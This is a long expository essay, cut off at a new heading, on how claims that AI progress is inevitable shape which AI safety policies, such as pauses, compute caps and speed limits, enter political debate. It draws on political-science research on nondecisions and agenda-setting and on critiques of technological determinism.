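# How treating AI progress as inevitable affects which safety policies get debated

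## What is said to be inevitable, and which policies are at stake

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown more capable year after year, and many people who work on AI policy expect this to continue whatever governments, companies or the public choose. A statement of this view is an inevitability claim. Some proposals for making AI safer work by changing the pace of progress: a pause in training, a cap on computing power, a deliberate slowdown or a ban. Someone who thinks nobody can change the pace has no reason to discuss them. Critics of the AI industry argue that inevitability claims have kept such proposals out of politics in this way. Others answer that the claims are true, because competition between firms and states keeps any of them from stopping. People mean several different things when they call AI progress inevitable, so judging between the two sides requires knowing which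 meaning is in use.

### Capability growth

Capability growth is the increase in what the most advanced AI systems can do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs with billions or more of adjustable numbers. A company sets these numbers by training the program to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then training it on tasks that earn a score (reinforcement learning). Engineers call the amount of arithmetic this takes compute. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the "scaling laws" that Amodei and the other founders of the AI company Anthropic helped to document, under which AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which captures how well a raw model compresses text, with lower numbers better. Kaplan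 (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares the loss curves of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and both fall over time.

Compute is only one source of AI progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's public recipe for building a model with each year's public collection of training text, from 2019 to 2025, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiments were small, using at most 10^19 operations, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models. A newer source of progress is AI that does AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has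 become better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The mix of sources matters for policy because governments can track chips far more easily than new ideas.

### Three claims under one word

The technical claim is that more compute, better data and better algorithms will keep producing more capable systems. Researchers have disputed this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Capabilities have grown greatly since then, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers expected in 2025 than of any limit on the methods. Even so, Amodei states the claim conditionally in his January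 essay ("If the exponential continues") and grants that this is not certain.

The strategic claim is that if one developer or country stops, another will build the same thing. It rests on race dynamics, the incentives that push each developer or state to go faster because it expects the others to. The political claim is that no government will agree to stop, or to make its companies stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports a mild version of this claim from the US Congress, where senators expected none of three pending AI proposals to advance.

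The technical, strategic and political claims can each be true without the others, though people often merge them, as Amodei's January essay does in a single paragraph. If scaling worked perfectly but one company owned every advanced chip, the technical claim would be true and the strategic claim false, because no rival could take over if that company stopped. The strategic claim would be true and the political claim false if two states would each carry on after the other stopped alone, but would both sign a treaty to stop together.

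### Forecasts and no-effect claims

A further, more damaging ambiguity is whether "inevitable" is a forecast of what will happen if nothing is done or a claim that it will happen whatever is done. Only the second meaning rules out a policy option, because it implies that policy has no effect.

A forecast that AI capabilities will grow a lot over the next few years without new policy does not imply that they would grow just as much under any policy a government could adopt, however good the forecast is. If anything, a confident forecast is a reason to look harder at possible policies. This is why epidemiologists project infections without countermeasures when they want a health ministry to take some. Many arguments about AI policy make an intermediate claim, that a policy would reduce growth somewhat but have some drawbacks. Such arguments are a reason to compare the policy with the alternatives,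 and so to debate it.

Trend lines make it easy to go from forecasting AI progress to claiming that policy will have no effect on it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecasting essay from 2026, uses a common measure called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The essay starts from a horizon of 87 hours at about the time of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview and supposes that it doubles every month for the seven months then left in the year. The result is 87 × 2^7 = 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The author calls the scenario unlikely and warns that the doubling time could change. A slide or a speech could easily omit those caveats and present the hypothetical as a prediction that AI will do five-year tasks by the end of the year.

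Yet the trend comes from a period in which several companies were building new models about as fast as they could, and the extrapolation holds only if they keep doing so. If all of them had stopped for two of the seven months, and the doublings had stopped too, five doublings from 87 hours would give 2,784 hours, a quarter of the original figure. In a real pause, progress would not stop completely, since companies would still find ways to get more out of the models they had. The chart can't be used to estimate how much progress would continue, because it includes no pause.

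This test gives different results for the three inevitability claims. The technical claim is nearly always a forecast, and on its own it gives no reason to drop any policy. A pause would hardly be needed if the methods were about to stop working. The political claim is about whether anyone will adopt p, and has no bearing on what p would do once adopted. It is also an odd claim for an official to rely on, since a senator who repeats it is partly forecasting how senators will vote.

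The strategic claim comes closest to a real no-effect claim. If rivals would fill the gap within weeks, then G(p) is about equal to G(0) for any p that binds one developer alone. The strength of this argument depends on how far behind the rivals are. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Amodei's reply to worries about China, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The strategic claim also applies only when some actors hold back while others continue. If everyone stopped, no rival would be left to fill the gap, so an argument against a joint pause must also claim that the others will not agree to it, or that they will agree and cheat.

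### The options, from disclosure to a ban

The restraint options are pauses, caps, slowdowns and bans. The other measures under discussion mostly do not affect the pace of AI progress. The table is ordered from least to most restrictive.

| Option | What it would require | Which claim, if true, would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | None, since the pace stays as it was |
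| Testing before release | Evaluators examine each advanced model before it goes into use | None, though the strategic claim makes long tests costly |
| Licensing | A regulator approves each advanced model before release | Strategic, for developers beyond the regulator's reach |
| Speed limit | Developers wait between steps, or keep growth below a set rate | Strategic, unless rivals keep to the same limit |
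| Compute cap | No developer trains with more than a fixed amount of compute | Technical, if better methods replace the missing compute; strategic, if the cap misses rivals |
| Pause | Developers stop training above a stated level for a time | Strategic, if one side pauses alone; political, if all must agree |
| Ban | Developers do not build a stated kind of system at all | Strategic, if one country bans alone; political, if all must agree |

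The order is rough, because a licensing office that refuses most applications would restrict companies more than a speed limit of a few days, and a ban on one narrow technique might restrict them less than a general pause.

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the political claim is false for disclosure. Disclosure can also help prepare for stronger measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute, all of which would be useful to anyone enforcing a slowdown.

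Testing produces information about a model, while licensing makes its release depend on approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill of each kind in the US Congress, though the two kinds overlap. The MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Covering internal use matters because a rule that governs only release lets a company keep training more capable models in private.

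Speed limits on AI development come in several designs because there is no agreed way to measure speed. The simplest is a waiting period before a new model may help to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Another design uses pretraining loss. By Kaplan's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" and cross each one only once their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a given milestone. A limit on pretraining loss alone would not cover whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

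In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose restricting what companies use their compute for. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and just over half goes to serving customers. They concede their basic method of checking is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have reason to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Legislators have begun to use similar language. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) covers a state bill with "speed limits" meant to slow AI advances.

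A cap on compute is easier to state than a cap on capabilities, but it restricts capabilities less as training data improves. On Patel and Han's figures, better data alone would have let a developer using its 2019 level of compute achieve by 2025 what had once taken twelve times as much compute. The cap would still have held that developer back, since an uncapped rival would have had more compute as well as the better data. But a cap that keeps capabilities below a given level in one year may not do so five years later. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) raises a related worry about Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations. If so little is enough, treaties that rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters could miss dangerous training elsewhere. A reply in the same thread notes that the company's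 strongest models may have used more. The SAFE draft would cover both kinds of cap by allowing a federal testing office to require bounds on the growth of capabilities "or on inputs to the development of frontier models".

A pause is temporary by definition, while a ban lasts until someone lifts it, but the distinction isn't always clear in bills either. Representative Ro Khanna was planning the Human Control Over AI Act when Stan (2026) reported on it in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The bill would prohibit self-improving AI, one driver of capability growth, and add criminal penalties, but the ban would end once federal safeguards exist. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In his September essay, Amodei distinguishes his own proposal, "pacing", from both a pause and a ban. Under pacing, companies would take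 time to make their models safe without halting training.

### Three positions

There are three main accounts of how inevitability claims affect these options. In the first, the claims keep officials from seriously considering workable restraint options, without anyone having to argue against them. Political scientists call this a nondecision. In the second, the claims describe a real constraint imposed by competition between firms and states, and officials who set restraint aside have understood their situation. In the third, people considered slowing down and rejected it because they expected it to do more harm than good, so belief in inevitability had little effect on the decision.

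The AI Now Institute supports the exclusion account when it describes a "veneer of inevitability" that gives governments an excuse for inaction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise argues that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what the market rewards. The other two accounts are easy to combine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and also asks for speed limits in law. Those two claims about a pause need separate evidence, because its feasibility depends on what rivals and governments would do, while its desirability depends on the harms and benefits of delay.

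Much of the disagreement can be checked against evidence. Researchers can examine whether officials left pauses and caps undiscussed, and whether they gave inevitability as the reason. They can test whether people who hear that nobody can stop AI become less willing to support restraint. They can estimate how soon rivals would replace a developer that stopped, and assess whether anyone could verify that all developers had stopped. They can also examine whether people who rejected a slowdown weighed its benefits and drawbacks or assumed it could not work.

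## How an option can be kept out of political debate

An option that officials never discuss leaves no votes, speeches or vetoes behind, so it is hard to show that anything kept it out. Political scientists took up this problem in the 1960s and 1970s while arguing about who held power in American cities. Some developed a theory of how a proposal can disappear without anyone defeating it, and others found serious faults in it.

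### Counting who wins

The argument started with Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Earlier writers had claimed that a small elite controlled American cities, and Dahl complained that they had never tested the claim against actual decisions. He defined A as having power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. According to Lukes's *Power* (2005), Dahl measured this by studying decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and whose proposals had failed. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential.

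Different people won in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran New Haven. The city's rich and its high society were also mostly different people. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, points out that Dahl's lists of 231 social notables and 238 economic notables had only 24 names in common.

The method's great strength is that other researchers can repeat the count, but it starts from decisions somebody made, so it misses issues that were kept from reaching a decision. Suppose a city has ten grievances, four of which would cost its main employer money if the council took them up, and the employer's friends keep those four from being raised. A researcher who studies the other six might find that the employer lost on three of them and conclude that power in the city is evenly spread.

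Dahl's partial answer was that elected politicians think about the next election, so voters influence decisions they take no part in, and almost any dissatisfied group will find a politician to speak for it. Lukes replies that Dahl looked only at groups that had gotten a hearing. Politicians can also anticipate punishment from a large employer as well as from voters.

### The second face of power

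E. E. Schattschneider made the underlying point a year before Dahl's book, in *The Semisovereign People*: "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Schattschneider reasoned that people can fight over only a few things at a time, and that what they choose to fight about determines who joins in and on which side. The way a party, legislature or committee system is organized therefore favors some conflicts and suppresses others. Schattschneider called this the "mobilization of bias".

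Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the idea against Dahl in a 1962 article, *Two Faces of Power*. They argued that people exercise power when they make open decisions, but also when they strengthen values or procedures that confine public debate to harmless issues. Stone (2006) calls the article's position neither elitist nor pluralist, "pluralist" being the usual label for Dahl's side.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives an example from a study of a town that its researchers called Springdale. The town's school administrators had real grievances. They also knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town traditionally settled everything unanimously, and that most of its leaders were not professionals, so they kept their grievances to themselves. They made no proposals for the town to reject, and the only decision anyone made was the administrators' decision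 to stay quiet.

The administrators were acting on an anticipated reaction when they did not raise a proposal because they expected it to fail or bring them trouble. Such expectations make it hard to infer influence from results. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills it will like. All of them pass, but the president may still have no power over Congress. They add in a footnote that people can also anticipate wrongly. Someone may give way to what another person seems to want, then discover that the other person wanted something else or never meant to punish anyone. So an official's silence shows that the official expected a penalty, but not whether there would have been one.

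Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, defined a nondecision as a decision that stifles a challenge, whether open or still unspoken, to the decision-maker's own values or interests. A demand may be stifled before anyone voices it, kept hidden by its supporters, or blocked before it reaches the body that could act on it. If all that fails, officials can still wreck the policy while carrying it out. Bachrach and Baratz applied the concept only where people had a grievance, even if they expressed it only in private. If everyone seemed content, a researcher should presume that they were, and the two suggested that perhaps only a philosopher could usefully take the question further.

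Lukes argued that the most effective use of power is to stop grievances from forming, by shaping what people notice and want. People may accept their position because "they can see or imagine no alternative to it", or because they think it natural and unchangeable. Of the mechanisms in this literature, this one is closest to an inevitability claim. Someone convinced that nobody can slow a technology down may never want to slow it down, in which case researchers will find no complaint.

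Going this far requires the researcher to say what people would have wanted under other conditions, which makes it easy for researchers to substitute their own wishes. Lukes therefore accepts that the researcher must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify the means by which someone prevented it. Lukes suggests watching what people do when the pressure on them eases, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Evidence can also come from India, where members of low castes who seemed to accept the caste system often took chances to rise within it, or converted to religions that preached equality. Lukes concedes that such evidence is never conclusive.

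### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to meet those burdens is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson wanted to know why some American cities had taken so long to make air pollution a political issue. He began with Gary and East Chicago, neighboring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago adopted an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not adopt one until 1962.

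According to Lukes's summary, Crenson traced Gary's delay mainly to the United States Steel Corporation, which had built the city and on which its prosperity depended. East Chicago had several steel companies, none of which held that position. In Crenson's account, U.S. Steel hardly ever intervened directly. For years its reputation was enough to stop anyone from raising the issue, and the company then frustrated attempts to raise it. When an ordinance came, largely because the state or federal government was threatening to step in, U.S. Steel had a decisive influence on its content.

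A company can keep an issue out of political debate without doing anything, provided everyone knows what it could do. An official in Gary considering a smoke ordinance would wonder how U.S. Steel would react, think of the jobs at the mill and turn to something else. The company did not have to threaten the official, or even know about the idea. Its silence also left campaigners without an opponent. One activist remembered executives who would agree that air pollution was terrible, "and pat you on the head", and then do nothing either way. The activist thought an open fight might have got something done. A fight would at least have given the newspapers a story and forced council members to take sides.

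Air pollution was also easy to keep out of political debate because the cost of controlling it falls on a few companies, which have strong reason to resist, while the benefit is spread thinly over everybody. Party leaders in such cities offered specific favors to specific people, and clean air could not be used this way because it benefits everyone.

Two cities are a small sample, so Crenson also analyzed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was less likely to become one where industry said nothing about it. Strong party organizations generally held the issue back, but they helped it where industry had a reputation for power. Issues also crowded each other out, as people tended to ignore dirty air where they were worried about business and industrial development.

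The comparison between the two cities doesn't isolate the company's influence, because Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance. The comparison of 51 cities helps with this problem but can't rule out every other cause. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compares two heavily industrial states that both worried about keeping their economies competitive. New Jersey built the stronger system of control after the Second World War, although Ohio had been a pioneer. Szymanski looks for the reason in the institutions each state had inherited, an explanation that would not depend on a company intimidating anyone.

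*Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer, 1974) examines water pollution in Gary, where the U.S. Steel works was using the Grand Calumet River as a sewer. Nobody had made this a local issue until Richard Hatcher ran for mayor in 1967 and promised an ordinance. Hatcher won, but no ordinance followed. Greer gives several reasons. At first the mayor controlled neither the city council nor the board of health. His staff gave the matter low priority and knew little about the river's condition, and the public put little pressure on them. Most of the pollution flowed away toward Chicago's water supply. Officials also had an unspoken fear that U.S. Steel would leave if they pressed it.

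Greer writes that this fear had an objective basis, because the cost of pollution controls often contributed to decisions to close older mills. Officials who kept quiet may have judged their situation correctly. Greer also reports that Hatcher later gained a council majority and still did not act. In 1971 he promised only to develop an ordinance "if it seems advisable". A lack of votes therefore does not fully explain the inaction, but Greer's evidence does not show how much of the rest was due to fear and how much to indifference.

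Companies elsewhere in the region were less discreet. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official, who said in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to call a council member and mention that "we could move this operation" for the city to leave its rules unenforced. Researchers can at least hope to find evidence of such calls.

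### Agendas and the people who write proposals

Other political scientists asked the opposite question, how issues get onto the agenda. The governmental agenda is the set of problems and options that officials are seriously considering. In *Participation in American Politics* (1972), Roger Cobb and Charles Elder distinguished it from a wider public agenda, the issues that people commonly think deserve attention and are the government's business. An issue can be on the public agenda for years without reaching the governmental one. A claim that something is inevitable could keep it off even the public agenda, because people who think no government can affect it have little reason to consider it the government's business.

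John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, follows the proposals themselves. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews, carried out between 1976 and 1979, with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Most proposals came from specialists: congressional staff, civil servants, academics and analysts for interest groups. These people circulate ideas among themselves for years, and most of the ideas die there, before any politician has to take a position on them. Kingdon found that the survivors tend to meet three criteria:

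- **Technical feasibility.** Specialists have to believe that the proposal would do what it is meant to do and that officials could carry it out.
- **Acceptable values.** It has to fit what the specialists themselves think is right.
- **Anticipated constraints.** They have to expect that the budget could bear it, that politicians would approve it and that the public would put up with it.

Politicians take up a surviving proposal when a disaster, a change of government or some other event opens what Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so politicians will usually pass over an option that nobody has worked out in detail.

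An inevitability claim mainly affects whether an option is judged feasible. A specialist who accepts the strategic claim rejects a pause by one country on technical feasibility, even if they want one. A specialist who accepts the political claim rejects it because of anticipated constraints. Someone who thinks that slowing AI down would do more harm than good rejects it based on values or an estimate of its effects, and needs no belief about inevitability. Finding out which criterion an option failed is therefore one way to tell whether it was excluded or rejected on its merits.

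The belief that a policy is infeasible can also reinforce itself. Specialists do not spend years designing inspections for a treaty they think impossible, so when someone does propose the treaty, there is no inspection plan. The lack of a plan then looks like proof that the treaty was never practical.

Still, most of the options this filter removes deserve to be removed. Nobody would call it suppression if specialists rejected a plan to power the railways by perpetual motion. Dropping an option as "unworkable" is justified if people examined it and found that it would not work. To call it exclusion, one has to show that they took its unworkability for granted, or that someone had an interest in their doing so.

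*Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), by Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross, ranks the tactics people use to keep an issue off the agenda by the effort and resources they require. Ignoring the issue, or denying that there is a problem, requires almost none. Attacking the people who raise it requires more, as does placating them with a committee or a token measure. Economic threats, legal action and violence require the most. The executives in Gary who nodded and did nothing were therefore getting their result with very little effort. Saying that nothing can be done also takes little effort, and unlike denial, it lets the speaker fully agree about how serious the problem is.

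Exclusion does not always last. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), found that American policies tend to stay much the same for long periods and then change abruptly. During the quiet periods, a small group of officials and experts controls an issue, helped by its favorable public image. Civilian nuclear power is one of their main cases. In the 1950s, nuclear power was associated with progress and cheap energy, and one federal commission and one joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Critics then drew attention to its dangers and took their case to the courts, the states and other committees. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. By the end of the decade, American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. A prediction in 1960 that serious opposition to nuclear power had no future in American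 politics would have been wrong, despite plenty of evidence for it at the time.

### The trouble with studying what did not happen

Dahl's allies thought research on nondecisions could not be done properly. Nelson Polsby argued in 1963 that for every event there is an infinity of things that might have happened instead, and asked which a researcher should study. An outsider who picks the ones that seem important will find whatever they were looking for. Lukes quotes Polsby's solution, which was to study outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get.

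Wolfinger thought the data needed to study nondecisions would be hard or impossible to collect, and doubted that they would support sensible conclusions about power even if collected. Wolfinger also complained that Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 definition was so loose that decision-makers seemed to commit a nondecision whenever they won. In their own study of Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions, so it is hard to think of an appointment that their definition would exclude.

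A group's silence can be misleading evidence of its power, as it was in New Haven. The mayor, Richard Lee, had set up a commission of prominent citizens, many of them businessmen, which never objected to his redevelopment plans. Dahl's critics inferred that Lee proposed only what business would accept. Wolfinger, who had observed Lee at first hand, thought that Lee had won the commission over and was using it, and reports that by the early 1960s it had a reputation in the city for being under the mayor's control. The commission's silence is consistent with both accounts. Anticipated reactions also do not always protect the powerful. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most of the leading businessmen favored a "right-to-work" law, which would have limited the power of unions, but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure lost.

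*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) argues that Bachrach and Baratz used one word for two different things: a person or group secretly suppressing an issue, and the general bias of a system keeping it down with nobody in control. Evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. Debnam admired the ingenuity of Crenson's study of 51 cities but thought it reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". Debnam believed that a failure to act is evidence of power only if it was intentional.

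Bachrach and Baratz had answered part of this in 1963. They granted that nobody can see a nondecision, but said a researcher can see a grievance and the rules and values that stop it from becoming an issue. Frey (1971), in *Comment*, turned this reply into a two-step procedure. The researcher first shows, from theory or from comparison with other places, that somebody would be expected to have raised the issue, and then looks for what stopped them. Bachrach and Baratz (1975), replying to Debnam in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, accused their critic of calling the same acts both observable and unobservable. They also conceded that their own idea of interests was probably too narrow for cases in which nobody dissents.

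Lukes disagrees with Debnam about intention. He argues that a drug company selling a dangerous medicine has power over its customers even if its managers did not know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette makers, in his view, had no such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, an expert who repeats that AI progress is unstoppable could help keep an option off the agenda without wanting to silence anybody.

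These replies deal fairly well with the complaint that nondecisions are invisible, but the complaint that the theory can explain anything is harder to answer. Wolfinger argued that when people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, either power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the case alone. Lukes replies that power may have been exercised even when this is hard to prove. That is true, but it gives no reason to believe that power was exercised in any particular case. The Gary case is persuasive because it can be compared with East Chicago, a similar city where people did act.

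### A four-part test

The dispute yields four conditions for saying that something kept an option out of debate:

1. **People wanted the option.** This is Polsby's requirement, and it stops researchers from choosing non-events to suit themselves. Polls can meet it, and so can organized campaigns or private complaints.
2. **Specialists knew of it.** Otherwise its absence may only mean that nobody had thought of it. They need not have supported it, since Kingdon's filter may be the very thing that removed it.
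3. **An observable step kept it out.** Silence alone is not enough. The step could be a threat, a hearing that a committee chair refused to hold, a clause that someone struck from a draft, or an official's admission of having dropped the idea because it could not succeed. It has to come before any open decision, because a bill that loses a vote after a full debate has simply lost.
4. **A comparable case without that step went differently.** The comparison can be with another place, another period or a similar issue. It answers Wolfinger's dilemma as far as anything can.

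Crenson's own case does well on this test, though not perfectly.

| Condition | Air pollution in Gary | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| People wanted it | Activists campaigned for an ordinance | Good for the activists. For other residents it is an inference, and some may have preferred smoke to the risk of losing jobs |
| Specialists knew of it | East Chicago had adopted an ordinance in 1949 | Good |
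| An observable step kept it out | U.S. Steel's executives avoided taking a position | Mixed, since much of the effect came from the company's reputation |
| A comparable case went differently | East Chicago acted 13 years earlier, and the 51 cities fit the pattern | Fairly good, but East Chicago also lacked a strong party organization |

The test is stricter than Lukes's theory and will miss some real cases. An inevitability claim has the most effect when it persuades people so thoroughly that they no longer want a pause, but the option then fails the first condition. Survey experiments can identify some of these cases.

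An option can pass the test and still be a bad one, and the belief that kept it out of debate can still be true. Gary's officials avoided a fight over pollution partly because they thought U.S. Steel might leave, and they had some reason to think so. Similarly, an official who leaves a pause out of an AI bill because they believe rivals would carry on may be keeping an option out of debate and still be right about the competition.

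## The case that inevitability claims shut out pauses and caps

Historians and sociologists were debating technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a course of its own, decades before anyone proposed pausing AI. *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) describes two forms of this belief: that technology develops along a path set by its own nature, and that it changes society in predictable ways. Histories of particular inventions have given scholars good reason to doubt both, because they are full of people making choices. But a false belief can still influence politics, and critics of the AI industry think this one has shut pauses and caps out of the debate.

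### A belief that keeps technology out of politics

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is an early statement of the worry. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) reads Winner as arguing that technology escapes control mainly because societies neglect to control it. They let inventors, companies and markets decide which technologies are worth having, and then expect citizens to adapt. Someone who believes technology advances by itself will think the government's only job is to help people adjust.

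Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, who edited *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), distinguished hard determinism, in which machines directly cause social change, from soft determinism, in which they do so through the surrounding society and culture. Most people who call AI progress unstoppable hold something like the soft version. They think competition forces people to build AI, rather than computer chips themselves. Dotson quotes the historian Rosalind Williams, who wrote that people face "market determinism" more than technological determinism.

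By the 2000s many scholars regarded determinism as a crude mistake they had already refuted. Sally Wyatt objected in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) that dismissing the idea is not enough, because it survives in a public discourse that "seeks to render technology opaque and beyond political intervention and control". Dotson quotes this passage and treats determinism as a source of nondecisions, because it makes choices that would hurt powerful interests seem unthinkable or infeasible.

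Dotson's main example is American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, supporters of large industrial farms popularized the word "agribusiness", which made such farms sound like the next stage of progress. Farm policy moved toward corporate subsidies, and people who wanted smaller, more local farms have been at a disadvantage since. Dotson calls the word only one factor in the change, and the example does not show how much it mattered.

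### How executives defended two mergers

Leonardi and Jackson studied how company leaders use claims of inevitability. They collected nearly 250 news articles from 1998 to 2002, together with speeches, press releases and official messages, about two American mergers. In the first, a five-year-old company laying fiber-optic cable, Qwest, bought US West, a telephone company with 25 million customers. In the second, the internet provider AOL bought the media group Time Warner. Analysts said Qwest and US West had incompatible technologies and cultures. Critics of the AOL deal feared it would reduce competition and weaken journalistic standards.

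The executives answered largely by talking about the internet. A Qwest board member said of fiber optics, "We can't do anything to change it", so the company might as well benefit. The leaders of AOL and Time Warner said that televisions, computers and telephones were merging anyway, and that their companies' merger was part of this change. Leonardi and Jackson point out that this is a curious argument, because the change was supposedly bound to happen and yet needed the merger. If the change was bound to happen, regulators could have blocked the deal without preventing the change.

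Leonardi and Jackson call the result discursive closure, meaning that the way people talk about an issue suppresses conflict over it. They take the idea from the communication scholar Stanley Deetz, who listed several ways this happens. The one most relevant to AI is pacification, in which a speaker appears to engage with an objection but shifts the conversation from things the participants can change to things they cannot. For example, an executive who is asked whether a merger will hurt consumers talks about the digital economy instead.

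The study covers what executives said but does not show that anyone dropped an objection as a result. Several groups contested each merger despite the rhetoric. Any effect was also short-lived, and these leaders' successors repeatedly attacked the internet enthusiasm of the years before.

### The same charge about AI

The AI Now Institute traces the "veneer of inevitability" around AI to talk of artificial general intelligence. Companies say it is months or years away, and that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will". One of the institute's examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's harm to the climate. He argued that because people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, it was better to build more data centers and let AI solve the problem.

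Most of the AI Now Institute's evidence on regulation concerns the argument that laws will slow innovation, rather than the claim that progress is inevitable. The institute describes the campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and reviews for the most advanced AI models. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned the governor about the bill's effect on "the innovation economy of California", and the governor vetoed it. People who make this argument believe that laws can slow innovation, which is nearly the opposite of calling progress unstoppable. Their view is closer to what Dotson calls permissionless innovation, the principle that inventors should be free to go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

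The institute also complains that warnings about human extinction narrowed the debate to acceleration versus deceleration. If that is right, slowing down was one of the two options under discussion, and other policies were crowded out, such as action against the harms AI already causes.

*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) argues that Cold War narratives about AI made export controls seem natural and cooperation on AI safety seem "naive or even dangerous". In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol and then China's Ke Jie at the board game Go. Two months after the second match, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", *Wired* magazine announced an AI cold war, and by 2021 a commission set up by the US Congress was using similar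 language. China's plan had not mentioned the United States, and Canada had published a national strategy four months earlier without causing similar alarm.

These events fit the idea that a story led to the policy about as well as they fit a simpler explanation, that two rival powers noticed the same valuable technology. Canada isn't a military rival of the United States, so its plan would have caused less alarm whatever stories Americans were telling.

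Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, extend the criticism of inevitability claims to people who want AI stopped. They compared three texts: a manifesto for faster progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, a statement about AI and inequality by the Distributed AI Research Institute, and a case for halting advanced AI by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that each text treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and so leaves little room for other policies. They call MIRI's case fatalistic because it presents a global "off switch" as the only alternative to catastrophe.

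But MIRI predicts disaster if companies carry on, and asks governments to stop them. It does not claim that policy would have no effect. Its argument may well make milder policies look useless, but it cannot keep a halt out of the debate.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes this complaint about Amodei's influential January 2026 essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the essay tries to be helpful while "narrowing the window of potential actions". Amodei warns against "doomerism" and advises governments to intervene as surgically as possible. Mowshowitz thinks this presents Amodei as the sensible middle between two extremes and makes anyone who asks for more intervention sound like a zealot.

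### What worried people told Katja Grace

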